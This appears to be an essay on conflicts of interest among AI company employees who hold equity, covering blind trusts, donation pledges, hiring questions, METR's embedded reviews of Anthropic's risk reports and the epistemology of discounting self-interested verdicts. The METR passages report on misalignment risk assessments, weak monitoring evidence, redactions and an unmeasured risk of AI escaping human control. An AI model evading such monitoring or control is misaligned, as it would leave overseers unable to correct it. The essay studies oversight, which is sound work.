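Recusal requires a colleague without a stake who can decide instead, and a company that pays nearly everyone in shares may not have one. American judges had this problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute about federal judges' pay. Every federal judge had an interest in the result, so the Supreme Court decided the case anyway, citing the rule of necessity. It ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

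A blind trust does not remove a conflict of interest right away. The owner hands her investments to a trustee, who can buy and sell without telling her, but she knows what she put in. An employee of an AI company whose trust began with $10 million of her employer's shares would have the same conflict until she learned, or could safely assume, that the trustee had sold them. Selling the shares herself would remove her stake. American officials who have to sell can postpone the tax on their gains if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds, and lawmakers could offer AI evaluators the same terms.

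OpenAI once capped what investors and employees could earn from its success. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that this works. He argues that capping people's profits makes them more averse to financial risk, and so less willing to give up value today for a better result later, as a safety delay may require.

The effect depends on how close an employee is to her cap. Suppose the cap is $10 million. If her shares would be worth $40 million without the cap, a 30% fall leaves them at $28 million and she still gets $10 million, so the delay costs her nothing. If her shares are worth exactly $10 million, the same fall costs her $3 million, and she gains nothing if the delay later makes the company more valuable than before.

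### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

The person who wrote the cash-pay post raised the problem with Joe Carlsmith when he announced that he was joining Anthropic, and Carlsmith answered in the comments. He agreed that the conflict is real for safety staff and other employees, and most of all for leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He said shares might bias his beliefs and, even if his beliefs stayed accurate, might give him a reason to prefer something worse for the world. He thought refusing them would go a long way towards solving both problems and would let outsiders see that he had done so, though wanting to protect a cash salary could also bias him.

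He weighed this against what the money could do. He could donate much of it, and he guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that various Anthropic employees had not refused their equity. The money would also give him security and the freedom to choose his next job, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to accept the equity and the conflict for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares if he later decided to.

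The weak point is that he will make the later decision as a shareholder among other shareholders. He would be better protected if he had written down, before any shares vested, what would make him give them up. Most advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment refused an avoidable conflict when they knew they would have to disclose it, but refusing cost them at most $5.

Carlsmith also distinguished between paying safety staff the same amount in cash and expecting them to give up their equity. If two-thirds of an engineer's pay is equity, a safety researcher on the same package who refuses it earns a third as much. Carlsmith pointed out that strong researchers who care about both safety and money would then find other jobs at the company more attractive. Voluntary refusal therefore makes the most scrupulous people bear a cost that the company would bear if it paid them the full amount in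 cash.

### Pledging shares to charity

Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). As with employees' pledges, the donor still gains from a higher share price. If the price fell by 30%, a cofounder with $20 billion in equity would lose $1.2 billion personally, and their causes would lose $4.8 billion.

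Anthropic matches employees' gifts with its own shares, so the charities also gain from a higher price for as long as they hold them.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, went further. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, told The New York Times through a spokesperson that they had moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so as not to profit personally. That removes the selfish interest, but the couple also fund a large grant-making organisation and may still care how much the non-profit has to spend.

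Giving shares away now and letting the charity sell them removes more of the conflict than promising them for later. Employees can do this through a donor-advised fund, an account that takes irrevocable gifts of shares and lets the donor recommend grants. The fund can sell the shares at once, after which their price no longer affects the gift. However, AsiaOne reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. The historian Benjamin Soskis told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", so some of the promised money may never be given.

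An employee who has promised half her wealth to charity might also feel that the pledge settles whether her work is justified. This would be a form of moral licensing, but the evidence for that effect is weak, and no study described here tested pledges.

### Hiring people who say they would accept the loss

Mills reports that Anthropic's question about its stock falling to zero comes in a culture interview that every candidate takes. One applicant recalled that, in the question, the stock fell because the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that cost revenue. A candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

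Suppose 60 of 100 candidates would accept the loss and 40 would not, and half of the 40 say so. If Anthropic rejects those 20, the share of candidates who would not accept the loss falls from 40% to 25%. But it has rejected the 20 who admitted this, and the other 20 have shown that they will tell an interviewer what he wants to hear. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, which presumably covers this question.

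Even a sincere answer is a prediction, and Epley and Dunning's students predicted their own generosity badly. The candidate has no shares when she answers, but two years later she may have $10 million of them and a mortgage. Anthropic also asks candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is better evidence because it concerns something they did, though interviewers can rarely check the story.

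The company has never faced the choice it asks candidates to imagine. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's list of decisions that Amodei says were costly and made AI safer, such as supporting California's AI safety law and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly. Mills is less sure that such choices lose money overall. After Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models without restrictions, it lost government contracts, but its Claude app reached first place in American app stores.

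### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company can also leave its insiders' pay unchanged and have outsiders check their conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess. The LessWrong post proposed the same rule for insiders.

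METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

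*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

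So the outsiders agreed with the insiders' verdict but disagreed about how well the insiders had supported it. A self-serving bias could explain this, since people check a welcome conclusion less strictly. But Anthropic's staff had also acted against their own interest. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they had just raised their rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", a few months before the company listed. They had disclosed an eleven-month gap they had missed in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. And outside evaluators have a small interest in finding fault, because a reviewer who always agrees looks unnecessary.

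A later dispute shows that even rounding a single number leaves room for bias. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was true, and the private report did say that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the public wording was also the more reassuring way to round. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning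 threshold.

### Who pays and who can redact

For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but it did neither. METR changed only minor wording and points of method after Anthropic commented. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto for the embedded work but kept the power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic used this power to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

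The difference probably comes from how much METR saw, since closer access gives a company more to hide. The October reviewers worked from one internal report. For the November assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

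Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, even on safety grounds, but it means a company with a stake in the verdict decided which evidence the public could see. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it. METR did keep the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on that material.

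Money looks like less of a problem. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the firm under audit would generally count as conflicted. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and he objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

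He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, but the terms do not settle his objections. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments suggest that such closeness matters less than whom an evaluator answers to. METR answers to its donors and the public, which puts it in a better position than an auditor who needs the client's business next year. Its published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it can use that freedom.

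Independent judges may still lack power. Weiss argues that outsiders with no financial interest, such as independent trustees, often know less about the technology than the founders do and depend on people who control the money and computing power. If he is right, these outsiders may give in when the alternative is the company failing. METR has less formal power than a trustee, since it can publish a report but cannot stop a release.

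In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR's findings on Anthropic appeared the same month, and by then both companies had settled on similar terms, under which outsiders write the conclusions and the company controls some of the evidence.

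### What happened when others changed who pays the auditor

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that Moore and colleagues blamed for bias in accounting.

The best evidence on changing the conflict comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Under this system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other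 inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Many of the false readings were also probably deliberate, which makes this better evidence about dishonesty than about sincere bias. Still, it was a field experiment with working auditors, and only the repeated measurements are specific to pollution. Governments could pool the companies' fees and assign AI auditors at random.

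Rotating auditors has a poorer record. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after a fixed number of years, so that no auditor grows too close to a client. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that this raised costs and that accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later, apparently because new auditors take time to learn the business. New AI evaluators would also need time to learn the models, which change every few months, and very few people are qualified to take over the work.

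The Indian reform also relied on a second inspector being able to measure the same chimney and find out whether the first had told the truth. AI evaluation lacks such a check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature and that the evidence should be public so that people can work out what the standards ought to be. Even an auditor with no stake in the result would have to rely heavily on judgment, and other experts could not check that judgment if the company had redacted most of the evidence.

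## How far should people discount a verdict in their own favour?

When a company controls the evidence, outsiders have to rely mostly on what its staff tell them, and an employee thinking about her own job has to rely mostly on her own judgement. Both have to decide how much weight to give her verdict. She may object that her shares in the company are irrelevant, because a claim such as "our monitoring catches most dangerous behaviour by our models" is true or false whoever pays her.

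### Arguments, verdicts and selections

Her objection is correct but incomplete. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is an error that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that benzene molecules are rings, said the idea came to him as he dozed and pictured a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it.

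Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, gives the example of Plato, who argued that philosophers are the people most likely to have true courage. Readers suspect him of bias because hardly anyone but a philosopher would give that answer. This suspicion is a good reason to read his argument closely, but a critic still has to find a mistake in it to show that he was wrong.

Often the employee gives no argument. If she says only that she has thought about it for two years and believes her company does more good than harm, a listener has no premises to check, only her word. How much weight her word deserves depends on how often someone in her position would say the same thing if it were false. Her motive is evidence about that, so considering it is not a fallacy.

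She might also give real arguments but choose them one-sidedly. Suppose there are ten good points for working at a frontier AI developer and ten against, and she mentions seven for and two against. All nine may be true, but a listener who hears only those will think better of the work than if he had heard all twenty. Ballantyne (2015) gives a similar courtroom example in a footnote to *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. A sensible juror knows that a lawyer will look for experts who help her side, so he may discount what they say without suspecting any of them of bias.

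The employee can't dismiss her own doubts by appealing to the genetic fallacy either. She can inspect all her arguments, but she also collected them. If she checked the case against her work more strictly than the case for it, as Ditto and Lopez's students did with bad news, she is left with a biased selection too.

### The size of the discount

An example with invented numbers shows how much a conflict of interest should matter. Before hearing a judge's verdict, a listener thinks a piece of work is equally likely to be justified or unjustified. An impartial judge says "justified" in 80% of cases where the work is justified and 20% of cases where it is not. A judge with a conflict of interest says it in 95% of cases where the work is justified and 60% of cases where it is not.

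| | Impartial judge | Conflicted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Says "justified" about justified work | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Says "justified" about unjustified work | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Chance that the work is justified after the verdict "justified" | 80% | 61% |
| Chance that the work is justified after the verdict "unjustified" | 20% | 11% |

Over these 200 cases, the conflicted judge says "justified" 155 times and is right in 95 of them (61%). The judge says "unjustified" 45 times, and the work is in fact justified in five of those cases (11%).

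A verdict in the judge's own favour is therefore weak evidence, but it is a mistake to ignore it. American courts once made that mistake with defendants. Ballantyne mentions that Susan B. Anthony, the campaigner for women's right to vote, could not testify at her trial for voting illegally, because a defendant's testimony was presumed to be biased. American courts now let defendants testify and leave jurors to decide how much to believe them.

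A verdict of "unjustified" is stronger evidence from a judge with a conflict of interest than from an impartial one, because the conflicted judge had a reason not to reach it. Few people condemn work that pays them well unless something is wrong with it, which is why resignations like Coxon's impress people.

A verdict against one's own interest is strong evidence only if the judge still responds to the facts. Someone very attached to her company might call its work justified in 95% of justified cases and 90% of unjustified ones. In 200 cases, half of them justified, she would say "unjustified" 15 times and be wrong in five of those. Her verdict would therefore lower the chance that the work is justified only from 50% to 33%, a smaller drop than an impartial judge's verdict would produce. When such a person does turn against the company, the cause may well be something other than the facts,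 such as a quarrel with her manager.

### When should the cause of a belief shake it?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Harvard philosophers tended to reject the distinction, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

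Some explanations of a belief give no reason to doubt it. White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. A salary or a place at Oxford might cause a belief but cannot support it.

Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that White nevertheless thinks such influences matter only because they draw attention to disagreement. On his view, Cohen should be troubled that equally able people reached the opposite conclusion. White is also wary of requiring people to prove their reliability from independent evidence, since nobody could do this for all their beliefs at once. If he is right, the AI employee should worry less about her shares than about well-informed people without shares who disagree with her.

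Vavova disagrees, because a belief can be suspect even when everyone shares it, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. She imagines a volunteer who watches a short video, reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and finds the data convincing. The volunteer then learns by email that half the volunteers were shown hidden images in the video, which primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of them did. She can't reassure herself by remembering how convincing the data were, because the primed volunteers would remember the same thing.

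Vavova draws a rule from this case. People should lower or otherwise adjust their confidence to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, and that reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough, because the rule would then undermine every belief anyone holds. The experimenter might have been primed too, but she has no evidence of it and can keep her belief as it was.

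An employee with $10 million in shares is closer to the volunteer than to the experimenter, because the accident case and similar experiments give her an independent reason for doubt. The volunteer knows that her chance of having been primed is one half, but the employee has no such figure. Vavova accepts that people cannot always correct for an influence, because doing so requires knowing how it affected them. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is a reason to investigate further but not to give up the belief. The employee's case may be one of these.

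If she does investigate, she has to avoid assuming the answer. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, defends a distinction that helps with this. Suppose a man works out that 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15. He then learns that before he started, someone gave him a drug that makes him get four out of five such sums wrong while feeling clear-headed. Christensen thinks his confidence in the answer should fall to about 20%, even though 15 is correct. The man may take account of facts about his reasoning, for example that he took the drug or checked his answer with a calculator, but he may not rely on the reasoning itself to show that it is sound.

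The employee may discount her verdict less if she held her view before the job offer, or if she once gave up well-paid work over a similar question, but not because her arguments still seem good to her.

People judging their own choices also can't rely on the feeling of having seen through a bad argument. Christensen considers a maths test in which some wrong answers look right at first. If I think I have spotted one of these decoys and an equally good friend chooses it, I am probably right, because people who think they have spotted a decoy usually have. But suppose the test has just as many correct answers that look like decoys, and my friend has been right as often as I have in past disagreements of this kind. My insight would feel the same, but it would give me no reason to prefer my answer to my friend's. AI staff tend to think that outsiders have fallen for the simple argument that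 refusing to build a dangerous technology prevents it. Critics think that staff have fallen for a convenient argument. A listener can't give much weight to either side's feeling until he knows how often it has been right.

### Accusing other people of bias

Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean discounting what people say by attributing a bias to them. Philosophers who disagree about much else accept that this can be reasonable, but he argues that people are entitled to do it much less often than they think.

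He takes an example from Christensen. You are at a school music contest and are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But suppose he is also a professional contest judge with training in how to avoid favouritism. Now it is much less clear that you can. So a person who debunks somebody else's opinion needs good reason to think that:

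1. the alleged influence does bias judgments of this kind;
2. it applies to this person;
3. nothing offsets it, which requires actually looking.

The person doing the debunking must also be free of the same influence, or else, Ballantyne warns, the method "will explode in our hands".

Critics of AI staff can partly meet the first condition, because experiments show that stakes bias judgments of fairness, though they don't show how large the bias would be in a case like this. Critics can easily meet the second, since the staff own shares. They seldom try to meet the third, which would mean asking whether a given employee had published her views before she joined, had given her shares away, or had often argued against her employer and been free to do so.

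Some evidence suggests that people also suspect bias too readily. Ballantyne cites a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich in which people sometimes expected others to be more biased than they were. In another study, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who agreed with it did, though they had no special knowledge of his motives.

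Kelly thinks that this link between disagreement and accusations of bias is partly rational. He compares a biased person to an archer who always misses low and to the left, rather than one whose arrows scatter. An observer has to know where the target is to see that the archer's shots drift to the left. Someone who is certain that frontier AI work is wrong will therefore see every employee who defends it as missing in the same direction, and someone certain that it is right will see the critics that way. The accusation of bias then depends on who is right, so it can't be used to settle the dispute.

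According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly also suggests that people who start with accurate views will judge other people and sources better and so become more accurate, while biased people will become less accurate. The reviewer accepts that an unbiased person is more likely to be right but denies that this makes her more rational. He imagines a man with a reliable inner compass that he has no reason to believe in. When blindfolded and spun round, the man points north ten times out of ten, but from his own point of view he is guessing. An unbiased employee may be in the same position, with a reliable verdict but no evidence that it is reliable.

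### Estimating one's own bias

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith advised people to divide themselves in two, with one part acting and the other judging as an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who knows the facts and has nothing to gain. He did not think this was easy. He called self-deceit "the source of half the disorders of human life", and he thought moral feelings were most open to corruption when indulgent spectators are close by and impartial ones are far away, as is the case for staff who spend their days among fellow shareholders.

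His remedy was to rely on general rules, which people form by watching how others behave and then have to apply to themselves. An employee could ask what she would think of a well-paid chemist at a tobacco company who defended his job by saying that somebody else would do the work if he left, that he made the cigarettes a little safer, and that he gave half his pay to hospitals. If she would not accept that defence from him, she needs to find a relevant difference between his case and hers.

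Even a conscientious employee cannot easily quantify her bias. Suppose she would call her work justified in 95% of the cases where it was. The value of her verdict as evidence then depends on how often she would also call unjustified work justified.

| How often she would call unjustified work "justified" | Chance that she is right when she says "justified" |
|---|---|
| 30% | 76% |
| 60% | 61% |
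| 90% | 51% |

She has to choose a row using the judgment she is trying to assess. Because of the bias blind spot, she will probably choose one near the top.

Ballantyne compares this to flying a small aircraft at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's thinking while leaving her sure that it is fine, so she should not trust her fuel calculations until an instrument shows that she has enough oxygen. In one of the physiologist J. S. Haldane's experiments in a low-pressure steel chamber, the two people inside turned blue and could hardly stand. When onlookers raised the pressure, one of the pair wrote an indignant note complaining about it. No comparable instrument detects self-serving bias. Researchers could measure a group's average bias in the bargaining experiments only because they had assigned people to opposite sides.

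Going over the arguments again is not a substitute for discounting the verdict. Christensen points out that repeating a calculation and getting the same answer is some evidence that the first attempt was correct. Repetition can catch random slips, such as forgetting to carry a one. But it doesn't correct a consistent error, just as an archer with a hitch in his shooting form will keep missing low and to the left. Arguing against one's own view can also backfire. Ballantyne quotes psychologists who found that the harder people try to think of opposing arguments, the more they often convince themselves that their first view was right. Listing weaknesses did help the bargainers in the accident case, but they only had to list a few, and a judge had already set the sum they were guessing.

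An employee can also correct too much. If her true rate is 30% and she assumes 90%, she will treat a 76% chance that her work is justified as only slightly above 50%, and may give up a job in which she was doing good. A person who is proud of her honesty may be especially prone to this, because judging herself harshly feels like proof that she is honest.

Guilt could push her the same way. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg found in 2009 that people who felt guilty and had no chance to make amends tended to punish themselves. Their experiments measured penalties, not beliefs, so it is only a guess that guilt also makes people judge their conduct too severely. But someone uneasy about earning twenty times what her sister earns as a nurse might be drawn to the case for resigning for reasons unrelated to AI. Her resignation would look like a verdict against her interest, so listeners would give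 it more weight than it deserved.

### Critics have stakes too

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The same month he incorporated xAI, which would have to catch up with OpenAI. A pause would have helped it do that, whatever his reasons for signing. Anyone could check the letter's arguments, and more than a thousand other people signed it, most of whom were not starting an AI company.

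Other critics have less obvious stakes. Non-profits that warn about AI depend on donors who share their fears, and would lose income if they announced that the danger had passed. When Bengio wrote a letter urging staff to resign, he wanted to hire them. A writer who has predicted disaster for ten years would be embarrassed to change his mind.

Critics can also have a financial interest in what they recommend. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems and might have gained business from the law. In July 2024, after opponents of the bill drew attention to his stake in the company, he gave up his equity.

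Discounting only one side's verdict can distort a listener's view as much as believing it too readily. Suppose a critic has an equal and opposite bias to the conflicted judge, and says "unjustified" in 95% of cases where that is true and 60% where it is not. An employee says her work is justified and the critic says it is not. If their errors are independent, the two verdicts cancel out, and a listener who was 50% confident that the work was justified should remain so. If he discounts the employee's verdict but treats the critic as impartial, his confidence falls to 28%.

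Critics may be less biased than staff, because few of them stand to lose $10 million by changing their minds and many could earn far more by joining the companies they criticise. But the agents in Moore and colleagues' study favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, and a critic whose friends, readers and employer all expect the same conclusion is under similar pressure. A listener can reasonably discount a critic's verdict less than a staff member's, but needs a reason for how much less besides agreeing with the critic.

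Learning about bias can make people's judgement worse. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, describes people who use their knowledge of biases to attack any argument they dislike. Someone who has read about self-serving bias can use it to dismiss every employee's opinion without listening, and an employee can do the same to every activist.

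### A stronger case or a better judge?

If an employee is wrong about whether to keep her job, most of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose that carrying on with harmful work would do nine times as much damage as giving up beneficial work. She should then carry on only if the chance that the work is beneficial is above 90%, because below that carrying on does more expected damage than giving it up. This threshold depends on the stakes, so it applies whoever the judge is. Her own verdict that the work is beneficial makes the chance only 61%, and a single impartial judge's makes it 80%, so neither is enough.

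That reasoning works if "justified" means that the work will turn out to do more good than harm. If it means that the work is worth the risk, all things considered, the judge has already allowed for the size of the possible damage, and demanding 90% would count much of it twice. In that case, she would mainly need a better judge. She should make clear which question she is asking before she seeks advice.

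Agreement among several judges can also make the case stronger. If two impartial judges err independently and both say "justified", the chance that the choice was justified rises to 94%. Reaching that figure takes six conflicted judges who agree, and their errors must also be independent. Colleagues who hold the same shares and hear the same talks from the same chief executive will tend to be wrong about the same things. If they all err in exactly the same cases, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one colleague's opinion, however many of them there are.

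When no impartial judge is available, requiring a wide margin can provide some of the same protection against bias. If the employee suspects that her stake could lead her to overestimate the benefits of her work by up to a factor of three, she can carry on only when her estimate is more than three times the cost. Saunders's refusal to accept a risky action whose estimated benefits were only 1.1 times its costs protects against bias in this way. However, the employee will also turn down work whose true benefits are twice its costs whenever she estimates them correctly.

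An employee who wants to stay at an AI company doesn't always need a stronger case than one who wants to leave. If Scott Alexander is right that catastrophe becomes more likely when careful people leave these companies, an employee who wrongly resigns also puts others at risk, and so does a critic who persuades her to. Both would then need as strong a case as an employee who wants to stay.
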